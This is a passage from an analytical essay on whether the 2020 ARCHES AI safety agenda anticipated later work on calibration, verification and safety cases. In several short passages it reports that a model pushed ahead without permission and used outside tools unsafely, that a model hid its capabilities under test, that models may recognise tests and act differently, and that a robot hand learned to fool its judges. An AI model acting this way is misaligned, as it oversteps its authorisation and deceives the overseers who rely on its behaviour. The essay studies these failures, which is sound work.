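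Hallucination is also a separate problem from miscalibration, not a new name for it, so hallucination research counts towards Direction 2 only where it measures or improves a model's confidence. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and a model that was wrong nine times out of ten could still be well calibrated if it reported 10% confidence each time.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

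Models tend to be better calibrated after pretraining than after the later training that turns them into assistants. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the calibration error on multiple-choice questions was 0.007 before this later training and 0.074 after. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests several causes, such as training on human feedback that rewards confident answers whether or not they are right. Another is fine-tuning that sharpens a model's probabilities, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues recommended for overconfident classifiers. These explanations are plausible, but the paper doesn't establish how much each contributes.

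Developers can make a model abstain more. OpenAI compared two of its small models on short factual questions when it publicized the paper by Kalai and colleagues in September 2025. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model scores slightly higher if only correct answers count. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer one −4.

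In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that uses this kind of penalty. Scores range from −100 to 100, and only three models in the first round scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13. It answered about 53% of the questions correctly, but gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest instead of declining. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis added the test to its main index, the sort of change Kalai and colleagues had asked for. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores can't be used to judge the systems of late 2026. But they show that a model can lead in knowledge and still be poor at recognizing what it doesn't know.

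### Three objects of proof

Formal proofs in AI research now concern three quite different kinds of object.

| Line of work | Object | What a proof establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network verification | One trained network | The output stays within limits for every input in a stated set | Other inputs, and any harm that nobody can express as a limit on the output |
| Guaranteed safe AI | An AI system and a model of its surroundings | The system keeps to a safety specification in that model, perhaps with a stated probability | Whether the model matches the world |
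| Machine-checked code and mathematics | A program or theorem from an AI system | The program meets its specification, or the theorem follows from its assumptions | Whether the specification captures what people wanted, and what else the AI system might do |

Since 2020, researchers have held an annual competition in **network verification**, the task Reluplex performed for collision avoidance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for correctly proving the property or finding an input that violates it, nothing for running out of time, and −150 for a wrong result. By the formula of Kalai and colleagues, answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer is more than 93.75% likely to be correct.

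The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on each neuron. For example, suppose a toy network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*), whose sum is the output, and we have to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits gives 2, which is too high for the proof. But ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so the output never exceeds 1. For harder problems, the limits from these lines are too loose, so the tool splits the inputs or a neuron's cases into parts and calculates limits for each part separately.

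The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the properties to be proved about it allow only a single pixel to change. The collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex study, with about 13,000 parameters, were still included. These sizes don't show what the tools managed to prove. The competition also included vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but their creators had deliberately made them small. They had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. DeepSeek-V3, one of the language models that Kalai and colleagues questioned, has about 600 billion parameters, nearly 8 million times as many as the largest of these transformers.

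Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size, and also because nobody has specified exactly what they must never do. The properties in the competition concern things like power limits on a transmission line or the stability of a small aircraft's controller, for which engineers can define failure exactly. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

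This line of research easily passes the identity test because it has the same question and standard of success as the work ARCHES cites, and uses some of the same networks.

**Guaranteed safe AI** is more ambitious. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to provide a quantitative safety guarantee using three components: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. For a system that runs a power grid, the world model might cover demand, weather and equipment failures, and the specification might forbid overloading any line.

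The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Suppose a proof puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall risk could then be about 1%, some ten thousand times the figure in the proof. Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in an August 2024 post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbols rather than the physical world, and that many of the threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a model that covers the effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution. This works better for a power grid than for an assistant that talks to millions of people about any subject.

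Later progress has been mostly in theory and tools. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme on the approach, directed by Dalrymple. Bengio and colleagues worked out how a system that is unsure which of several world models is right could still put a limit on the probability that an action will cause harm. No one appears to have published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose language model.

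Of the three lines of research, this one comes closest to the ambitious part of Direction 3, in which Critch and Krueger wanted formal safety criteria for a whole society. The question and the standard of success are nearly the same. There is also a link through Russell, who helped write the 2015 agenda that Direction 3 was meant to address, but that link doesn't depend on ARCHES.

The use of **machine-checked proofs** for AI-written work grew quickly in 2025. An AI system writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step. Even if the AI system hallucinates, the checker will reject a faulty proof. In July 2025, the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. In September, a group including Tegmark published *A benchmark for vericoding*, in which language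 models had to write programs together with proofs that the programs met a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language with a lot of built-in automation, but only 27% in Lean. In January 2026, people used GPT-5.2 to find an argument for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle to turn it into a Lean proof.

A checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the one people had in mind. Late in 2025, Aristotle proved a formal version of another Erdős problem, number 124. Mathematicians then pointed out that Erdős and his co-authors had published a harder version, which the proof did not settle.

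This line of work fails the identity test. Direction 3 was about whether an AI system is safe, whereas these proofs show that something the system wrote is correct. A model could write a correct sorting program and still misuse someone's password. Certigrad also used Lean, but people wrote its proofs, and the software they verified was for training AI. The newer work does match a narrower recommendation in ARCHES, to rely on as little unproven software as possible, but Lean's designers already followed that principle before 2020.

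### The probability that a system is aligned

No later work described here gives a calibrated probability, before deployment, that a system is aligned.

Decisions about real models are still far from the proposal. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain was making a judgement about test results and gave no probability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that is also not numerical.

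Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors working inside OpenAI, is investigating claims to which it could assign probabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz lists four of them, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. Apollo could say that it was 90% confident in each, but it has promised only two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. Bengio and colleagues' limit on harm is a number, but it applies to one action at a time and depends on the system's set of world models.

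Even if assessors published probabilities, it would be hard to tell whether they were calibrated. Suppose a company releases 20 models, each time saying it is 99% sure the model is aligned. If the true figure were only 95%, there would still be a 36% chance that all 20 were aligned, compared with 82% if the company was right. A perfect record would therefore be weak evidence of calibration, and few people would want to wait for more evidence. The track record so far also includes failures that nobody was looking for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests missed and that staff saw while using a new model internally.

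Critch and Krueger also asked for the probability that a system is not prepotent, and that probability may matter more than it seemed to in 2020. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have argued that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. Developers measure capabilities extensively, but those measurements don't amount to a probability of prepotence.

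No later work closely matches the proposal, so it is still original, but it can't yet be credited with anticipating a line of research.

### Caution at low confidence

Abstention is the obvious later version of this proposal, because a model that writes "I don't know" when its confidence is below a threshold is acting conservatively. The research on abstention is nearly all about doubt over facts, though, while Critch and Krueger were mainly interested in doubt about whether a decision is what people want.

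For AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, the equivalent of abstaining is to stop and ask. The formula from Kalai and colleagues still applies. Suppose deleting some old files would save the user a little trouble, but deleting them when the user wanted to keep them would do 99 times as much harm. The agent should go ahead only if it is more than 99% sure that the user wants the files gone. If the threshold is too high, the agent keeps asking. Jain described a similar trade-off for GPT-6.1 Astra, between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. The model was less lazy than its predecessors but, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

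OpenAI treats this as staying within an authorization, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the model calculates how likely the user is to approve. Other safeguards operate outside the model. Under OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, a training run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. This resembles the ARCHES suggestion of shutting down when in doubt, except that an unanswered alert from a monitoring system triggers the pause, rather than the model's own uncertainty.

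The later work is a partial match. Since the proposal already had precursors when ARCHES came out, the fitting verdict is "codified".

### Safety cases

The safety case is the nearest thing in 2026 to the formal arguments that Critch and Krueger predicted institutions would expect before deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts from a claim about safety, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

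*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the arguments a developer might use to show that a system is safe. For a fairly weak system, the developer can argue that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, and cite capability tests as evidence. For a more dangerous system, the developer has to argue that safeguards will work or that the system won't use its capabilities to do great harm. The argument from incapability is weakened by the possibility that a system may hide what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra could when testers told it to.

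Google DeepMind's safety framework already required a governance body to approve a safety case before general deployment of its riskier models, a rule that *All the labs AI safety plans* includes in its 2025 comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI went further in one respect, with guidelines that required structured documentation during training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines did not yet cover deployment.

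Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes some unusual features of the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a discovery such as a security flaw might invalidate the argument, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect. Mowshowitz doubted that this would be enough but thought it would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out.

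By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to public release. Soon afterwards, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring every company to show adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set capability level. InfoCom points out that they did not say who would enforce this.

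Whether safety cases match the prediction depends on what "formal" means. Critch and Krueger use it broadly, for methods driven by proof or argument rather than experiment. A safety case is an argument, and it makes assumptions explicit, which is the benefit they most wanted from one. But nearly all the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and no theorem connects the tests to the conclusion. A developer can only report that a model behaved well in many trials and explain why that should reassure people.

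The demand for arguments before deployment therefore merits "anticipated", but the demand for proof has no close match outside narrow systems. The prediction could easily have failed, since a company in 2020 could release a language model without making any such case. It also had a good precedent, because Critch and Krueger reasoned from bridges and rockets. The people who brought safety cases to AI took them from similar industries. Safety cases reached AI developers partly through the UK government's AI Security Institute. Jasmine Wang led a team there before she returned to OpenAI in 2025 and helped lead its safety-case programme, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them. On this evidence, Critch and Krueger and the developers borrowed separately from the same tradition.

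### Withheld specifications

The proposal to keep some formal criteria from developers until the final decision on deployment has no close match.

The verification competition is the closest match in form. Participants had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers published the final test sets, so nobody could tune a tool to the exact problems. The tests were of formal properties, and the organisers withheld them for the reason ARCHES gives. But the competition tested the verification tools, not the networks, and no deployment decision depended on the result.

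Held-out evaluations are much more common, but they involve no proof, and a developer is usually free to release a model that does badly on them.

Developers also have a strong reason to work directly on the failures they know about, rather than withhold specifications for an independent test. After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, improved the model's results on them, and found that the model then behaved more safely in actual use. Critch and Krueger had warned that developers might fix only the faults their checks detect, but here the fixes apparently carried over to real work. However, the independent test in this case was deployment itself, and withholding specifications is meant to provide such a test before deployment.

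ARCHES was concerned with developers who overfit to the tests. By 2026 there was also a risk that the model would recognize a test and behave differently during it, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, because a model may recognize the setting without having seen the question. A proof would avoid it, since a proof covers every input in its stated set and involves no test for the model to recognize. The proposal is therefore more attractive than it was in 2020, but there are still no suitable proofs about language models to withhold.

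## Evidence from citations: who cites ARCHES and what missing citations mean

Later researchers did some of what Critch and Krueger had proposed in ARCHES. If they got the ideas there, many of them would probably cite it. But citations can overstate or understate a paper's influence, because researchers sometimes cite papers that made no difference to their work and sometimes use ideas without citing the source.

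### Counting citations

ARCHES has no single citation count, because each database covers different documents. Rankless' *Andrew Critch*, an undated profile that draws on the open database OpenAlex, lists 11 papers and 63 citations for Critch. ARCHES is not among the titles shown, but six entries have no title. The most cited of those has 28 citations, so if ARCHES is one of the six, its count there is at most 28. The profile also lists a journal of butterfly and moth research among the places where Critch has published, so it is probably unreliable.

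*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, has well over a thousand citations on Google Scholar. ARCHES has far fewer, partly for reasons unrelated to influence. *Concrete Problems* came out four years earlier. The citation entry that Critch and Krueger provide gives Critch's own website, not arXiv, as the place of publication, and a database that matches papers by arXiv number can miss such a citation or count it toward a separate work. Databases also leave out most forum posts, where many alignment researchers publish. A fair comparison would take both counts from one database on the same day and divide each by the agenda's age.

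### What readers took from ARCHES

A citation count doesn't show which part of ARCHES people cited. If a paper on calibration cites ARCHES only as one of several warnings about extinction, the citation is no evidence about Direction 2. The sentence containing the citation shows whether it concerns existential risk in general, the division of cases by whether they involve one or many people and one or many AI systems, or a particular direction.

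Nearly all the documents that discuss ARCHES concern the first two. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter left out the research directions. According to a comment on the LessWrong page *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, including them would have made the summary too long, and the introduction and categorization seemed more important on average. This was a sensible choice for a newsletter. But subscribers who read only the summary could learn about prepotence and not about withheld specifications, so ARCHES can't have steered them towards that proposal.

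Other readers had similar interests. Another commenter on the same page singled out a passage on "AI pollution", which concerns losing control over the development of prepotent AI. *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, also on LessWrong, mentions the 29 directions and then describes the agenda as focused on prepotent AI. CHAI's announcement described only one idea, prepotence, which it called weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive sooner. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* cited ARCHES for its vocabulary.

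The clearest exception is the follow-up post of November 2020, in which Critch rates whole research areas, including interpretability, by how much they might reduce existential risk. He writes that he formed these views mostly while writing ARCHES. Researchers rarely state an agenda's influence so plainly, but Critch was a co-author of ARCHES.

These are forum posts and announcements, mostly from 2020, by writers who already cared about existential risk, so they are not a random sample of citing papers. A machine-learning researcher who took an idea from Direction 3 would have had no particular reason to write a post about it. Still, if early readers had thought the directions on transparency, calibration and verification were the valuable part, somebody would probably have said so.

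### Citations without influence

Even a citation to the right direction may mean little. For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues sent emails in 2018 to corresponding authors on papers from 2015, asking each about two works in the paper's reference list. About 15% replied, and these 9,380 people answered questions about 17,154 references.

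The main question, which had five possible answers, was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the paper. "Minor" meant an effect such as an extra sentence in the discussion, "major" meant an effect on a core part such as the choice of theory or method, and "very major" meant that the work had motivated the entire project. Teplitskiy and colleagues removed citations to the respondents' own work, because people rate their own papers more generously. Of the remaining references, about 54% had minor influence or less, and 17.6% had major or very major influence.

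Better-known works were also more likely to have had major influence. By their estimate, the chance was 6.2% for a cited work with a single citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000 and 20.6% for one with 10,000. One might have guessed the opposite, since people often cite famous papers for show.

Part of the explanation may be that researchers treat a low citation count as a sign of low quality. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents a work's citation count before asking them to rate it. Seeing the count lowered ratings of overall quality, significance, generalizability and novelty for papers in the less cited half of their field. Respondents were also less familiar with the less cited works. An agenda with few citations may therefore get fewer careful readers, whatever its merits.

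If 50 papers by other people cite ARCHES, then at rates between 6.2% and 15.6% it would have had a major influence on three to eight of them. Those few would be spread over 29 directions, prepotence and the delegation grid, so there might well be none for calibration. This is only a rough guide, because the survey covered 15 fields, from oncology to telecommunications, but not computer science. The answers also depended on people's memory of papers published about three years earlier.

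The survey question comes close to asking about steering, but it leaves out what would have happened otherwise.

### Checking reference lists

One can also start from the later papers and check whether they cite ARCHES. Nobody appears to have published such a check for Directions 1 to 3, so the reference lists of papers in those areas are not yet evidence for or against crediting ARCHES. One person could do the check in an afternoon.

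1. Choose about ten later works before looking at any of their references, so that the choice can't favour a result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and the 2025 report on the verification competition would cover a good range.
2. Search each list for the names Critch and Krueger as well as the title, since the entry may refer to a website.
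3. Copy the sentence that contains the citation and record which part of ARCHES it concerns.
4. Run the same search on a work whose authors certainly knew ARCHES.

The last step can use *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a later agenda on which Krueger had an advisory role. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions on scientific understanding, development and deployment methods, and sociotechnical problems. If it cites ARCHES, the search can detect a real connection. If it does not, then even a group that included an ARCHES author saw no need to cite it, so an omission by strangers would mean less.

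Neither result would show that ARCHES influenced anyone else. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which is about training for readable reasoning, is closely related to a proposal in Direction 1. But Krueger helped write it, so a citation to ARCHES there would be a self-citation and would not show influence on others either.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* page, Krueger writes that we are not prepared for "AGI, prepotent AI, or many other possible forms of transformative AI". The term "prepotent AI" comes from ARCHES, but he neither cites the paper nor explains the term. People don't usually put references in such a short statement, but a reader who relied on citations would miss an obvious connection to ARCHES.

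### How ideas lose their citations

An admirer of ARCHES could argue that its ideas are now so familiar that nobody thinks to cite it. This does happen in science. Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". He regarded it as the highest form of acknowledgement.

In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024) measured how common hidden citations are, meaning clear mentions of a discovery in papers that don't cite the work it came from. To find them, they applied the topic-finding method Latent Dirichlet Allocation to papers posted to arXiv up to January 2019.

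1. Collect the passages in which physicists cite a given paper, and pair each phrase in them with that paper.
2. Have the program sort the pairs into topics, so that phrases and papers that keep occurring together end up in the same one.
3. Call a phrase a catchphrase if more than 95% of its occurrences belong to one topic. "Quantum discord", the name of a kind of quantum correlation, occurred 1,919 times, and 1,916 of those were in a single topic.
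4. Call a paper foundational if it accounts for more than 5% of a topic's occurrences. One paper from 2001 accounted for 2,091 of the 9,742 in the quantum discord topic, or about 21%.
5. Search the full texts for papers that use a catchphrase but cite none of the topic's foundational papers. Each of these is a hidden citation.

This produced 343 topics in physics. Specialists checked a small number of them by hand, and the program had found nine out of ten of the foundational papers they would have chosen. On average, there were 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. Meng and colleagues write in their abstract that hidden citations outnumber explicit ones for influential discoveries. That is true of many discoveries, but the average is slightly below one to one. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation had 8.8 hidden citations for each explicit one. Meng and colleagues treat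 such figures for individual papers as provisional, because the method identifies topics and then has to divide the credit among papers.

Hidden citations were most common for the most discussed ideas. Among papers that mentioned a topic, the share that also cited its source fell as the number of mentions rose (a correlation of about −0.61), but it had almost no relation to the number of citations. The share also fell by roughly 20% in the 20 years after publication. The pattern was similar in computer science and biology.

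So a missing citation can't prove that an idea had no influence. But these figures also limit how much the argument can explain. Suppose that ten later works all drew on ARCHES, and that for each explicit citation there are *h* hidden ones. If the ten groups decided independently whether to cite it, the chance that none did would be

$$P(\text{none of ten}) = \left(\frac{h}{1+h}\right)^{10}$$

At the average ratio of 0.98, the chance that all ten reference lists would omit ARCHES is about one in 1,100. At the ratio for cosmic inflation, it is 34%. The first figure is too small because authors often copy references from each other, so their decisions are not independent. Even so, ordinary absorption would be a poor explanation if all ten lists did omit ARCHES. Anyone defending it would have to argue that ARCHES had been absorbed into common knowledge within six years as thoroughly as cosmic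 inflation, one of the most famous ideas in physics.

Hidden citations also tend to go to papers that are already famous. The foundational papers averaged 434 explicit citations, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers. Some papers with far fewer than 434 also had hidden citations, but people typically cite a discovery heavily before they stop citing it.

### Ideas that already had other sources

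A more basic objection for Directions 1 to 3 is that an idea can be absorbed from ARCHES only if people first credited it to ARCHES. Meng and colleagues found that a paper gathers hidden citations only if some phrase points almost exclusively to it. For example, experts associate "quantum discord" with the 2001 paper, but they don't associate "quantum mechanics" with any particular paper, so using that phrase is not a hidden citation.

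"Transparency", "calibration" and "formal verification", like "quantum mechanics", are too broad to identify a particular paper. More specific terms do identify particular papers, but not ARCHES. A 2026 paper that uses temperature scaling to correct a model's confidence and cites nobody contains a hidden citation of Guo and colleagues, or perhaps of Platt. A paper that discusses circuits in a neural network without a reference contains one of Olah and colleagues. Such papers would omit ARCHES even if no one in the field had ever read it, so the omission can't be a sign that the field had absorbed it.

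The specific proposals are a better place to look, because a few are unusual enough that a mention of them would suggest ARCHES as the source. But the most original ones, a calibrated probability that a system is aligned and formal criteria withheld from developers, have no close match in later work, so there are no papers that should have cited ARCHES for them. The proposals that later researchers took up mostly had other sources. For example, the demand for safety arguments before deployment reached AI developers from aviation and similar industries.

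The warning about explanations that merely convince is the hardest case. Experiments have since supported it, and it is specific enough that somebody might have got it from ARCHES. Showing this would require papers from about 2021 that cite ARCHES for the warning, and later ones that repeat it without the citation. The later papers alone would not be enough, because the idea could have come from OpenAI's 2017 description of a robot hand that learned to fool the people judging it.

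A search for the terms coined in ARCHES would miss any other phrase that the community had attached to the paper. This is a reasonable concern, because for 78.8% of the foundational papers that Meng and colleagues identified, the catchphrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract, which suggests that other people usually supplied it later. A quarter of the papers had catchphrases based on somebody's name. But ARCHES has no obvious catchphrase of this kind, and none named after Critch or Krueger is in use.

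When physicists mentioned a topic without citing its source, they often cited a review, a textbook or a paper that applied the idea. For most of the topics Meng and colleagues examined closely, about 60% of these hidden citations came from papers that cited another work that cited the source. A document that organises existing research resembles a review, and a successful one tends to collect citations that might otherwise have gone to the original papers. If researchers had adopted ARCHES as their guide to calibration and safety, some of them would now be citing it where they could have cited Guo and colleagues. Hidden citations are therefore a weaker explanation for missing citations when a document is judged to have "codified" a field than when it made a discovery.

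The defence is more plausible for the agenda's vocabulary. Critch and Krueger put "existential safety" in their title. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) begins by defining "AI existential safety research" and cites no source for the phrase. The institute knew about ARCHES, since it had interviewed Critch about it in 2020. One of the definition's examples of such research is setting out technical problems and arguing that solving them would reduce existential risk, which describes ARCHES very well.

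The definition itself, however, covers any catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", while ARCHES was concerned only with extinction. Its wording is nearly identical to the definition of existential risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002, and the opening doesn't cite him either.

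## Evidence from forecast scoring: how much the list predicted

An agenda's predictions can be correct even if nobody cites it, so the accuracy of ARCHES needs its own test. A checkable forecast needs a claim, a date, a probability and a rule that lets different people agree on whether the claim came true. For example, someone in May 2020 could have given a 70% chance that at least 50 papers at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference would be about interpretability, based on the topic each paper's authors chose at submission.

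The claims in Directions 1 to 3 of ARCHES have no dates, numerical probabilities or rules for judging them. Most are recommendations. For example, ARCHES argues that developers should withhold some formal criteria from the design process, but it doesn't predict that they will. A few sentences do make predictions. Direction 1 says that powerful AI systems will "likely eventually" make decisions too fast for people to oversee at all times. "Likely" gives a rough probability, but "eventually" sets no date by which the claim could fail. Direction 3 contains the prediction about formal arguments before deployment, and also predicts growing demand for tools that produce formal assessments automatically.

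Anyone scoring the claim about formal arguments has to supply its missing parts now. One version could be that by the end of 2026 at least two large developers will require a structured safety argument before releasing their most capable models. This would probably come true, judging by the policies of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Another version, that at least one large developer will require a mathematical proof about a model's behaviour, would almost certainly fail. Both readings are defensible because ARCHES uses "formal" broadly, but anyone choosing between them in 2026 already knows which one favours Critch and Krueger.

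### Safeguards against hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told judged that ending more probable than those who weren't. Somebody grading ARCHES in 2026 could similarly give credit for a vague sentence because they know what it could have meant, or deny credit for a good prediction because the result now seems inevitable.

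Some precautions would help.

1. Copy the items from the 2020 text, and fix the deadline and the standard for a match before looking at later work.
2. Mix in items from elsewhere, such as other agendas of the time and the session titles of a 2020 conference. Rewrite everything in one style so that graders can't tell which items came from ARCHES. A word like "prepotence" would give the source away.
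3. Ask one group to rate how specific each item is without seeing any later papers, and another group to look for matches.
4. Give each item to at least two graders and report how often they agree.
5. Report the items without a match as well as those with one.

Mixing in other items is the most useful precaution because it also provides a base rate. Nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of this kind for ARCHES.

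### Why broad items score cheaply

Information theory offers a way to say how much a correct prediction is worth. If an event had probability *p*, then learning that it happened gives

$$I = -\log_2 p$$

bits of information. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss. An item with an 80% base rate is worth 0.32 bits if it comes true, and an item with a 5% base rate is worth 4.3. A forecaster would need 13 or 14 successes of the first kind to match one of the second. "People will still work on transparency in six years" is the first kind of item, and a list with 29 of them could be almost entirely right without telling anyone much.

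This formula gives the full value to somebody who was certain. Forecasters usually state a probability, *q*, and one can compare it with the base rate, *b*:

$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} \log_2 \dfrac{q}{b} & \text{if the event happens} \\[2ex] \log_2 \dfrac{1-q}{1-b} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

A forecaster who gives 95% to an event with an 80% base rate gains 0.25 bits if it happens and loses 2 bits if it doesn't. One who gives 50% to an event with a 5% base rate gains 3.3 bits if it happens and loses 0.9 if it doesn't. Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Claiming certainty gains the most if the event happens, but the loss is infinite if it doesn't.

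ARCHES gives no value of *q*, so nobody can calculate the penalty for an unmatched item. That leaves only credit for matched items, which favors long lists because adding an item can never lower the score.

### The labels and the proposals

The table applies the first formula to the three labels and the six specific proposals. The last column uses the matches described in the sections on later research. The base rates are illustrative because nobody has measured them, and anyone who chooses them today already knows the outcomes.

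| Item | Illustrative base rate | Bits if matched | Match by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: transparency and explainability | 80% | 0.32 | Yes |
| Label: calibrated confidence reports | 80% | 0.32 | Yes |
| Label: formal verification | 80% | 0.32 | Yes |
| Faithful explanations | 50% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Transparency in training | 50% | 1.00 | Partial |
| Probability of alignment | 5% | 4.32 | None |
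| Caution at low confidence | 70% | 0.51 | Partial |
| Formal arguments before deployment | 20% | 2.32 | Partial |
| Withheld specifications | 5% | 4.32 | None |

The three labels get a rate of 80% because each had an active literature in 2020, and research areas of that size rarely disappear within six years. Caution at low confidence gets a high rate because other researchers had already proposed it. The two remaining proposals get 5% because they required developers to put substantial resources into something nobody knew how to do.

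The three labels together score 0.97 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit for correctly calling a coin toss. The six proposals score 1 bit if only the full match counts, and about 4.8 bits if partial matches count as full ones. Nearly half of that higher score comes from the prediction about formal arguments, while the two proposals that could have scored highest score zero.

Totals like these ignore the misses, so a fairer test compares the number of matches with the number expected. The six rates add up to 2.0, so a list with these chances would average two matches. ARCHES had between one and four, depending on how one treats the partial matches, so it did a little worse than expected under strict grading and rather well under generous grading. If the items were independent, a list with these chances would get four or more matches about 6% of the time. If the chance for formal arguments was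 really 50%, because engineers in other industries already had to provide them, that figure would rise to about 12%.

It is reasonable to read ARCHES as Critch and Krueger's advice rather than their predictions, but then its matches don't count as successful forecasts any more than its misses count as failed ones. Two statements are more than advice. The sentence about institutions expecting formal arguments is a forecast, although it lacks a date and a probability. The warning that training for convincing explanations teaches deception is a causal claim, so experiments can test it whether or not anyone took the advice.

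### Ideas matched to later papers

Measured base rates would be better than guesses, and two benchmarks from 2026 come close to providing them. Both test whether language models can anticipate research, so their match rates suggest how easily an idea can be matched to later research.

In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) had a language model propose 200 research ideas and compared them with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025. The ideas covered ten topics, including alignment and safety. For half of them, the model started from an existing paper and could look up others from before June 2023. For the rest, it got only a topic name and an instruction to propose an idea. A program then turned each idea, and the title and abstract of each paper, into an embedding. An idea matched a paper if the similarity between their embeddings was at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum.

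By this standard, 81% of the ideas based on existing papers had a match, compared with 42% of those based on a topic name. If these rates applied to ARCHES, a match would be worth 0.30 bits against the first group and 1.25 bits against the second. Matches for ARCHES have also had about two and a half times as long to appear. If an unmatched idea has the same chance of being matched in every 30-month period, the 42% rate rises to about 74% and the value of a match falls to 0.43 bits. Critch and Krueger knew the literature and cited it under each direction, so the first group is the more suitable comparison.

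The match rates depend heavily on the similarity threshold. Embeddings of AI papers are all very similar, with scores mostly between 0.91 and 0.98, so nearly every idea had a match at thresholds of 0.93 or below. Jiang chose 0.96 after trying a range of thresholds, because it separated the two groups well and still left enough matches to analyse. The ideas based on existing papers matched more often across the whole range, so that comparison depends less on the threshold than the 81% figure does.

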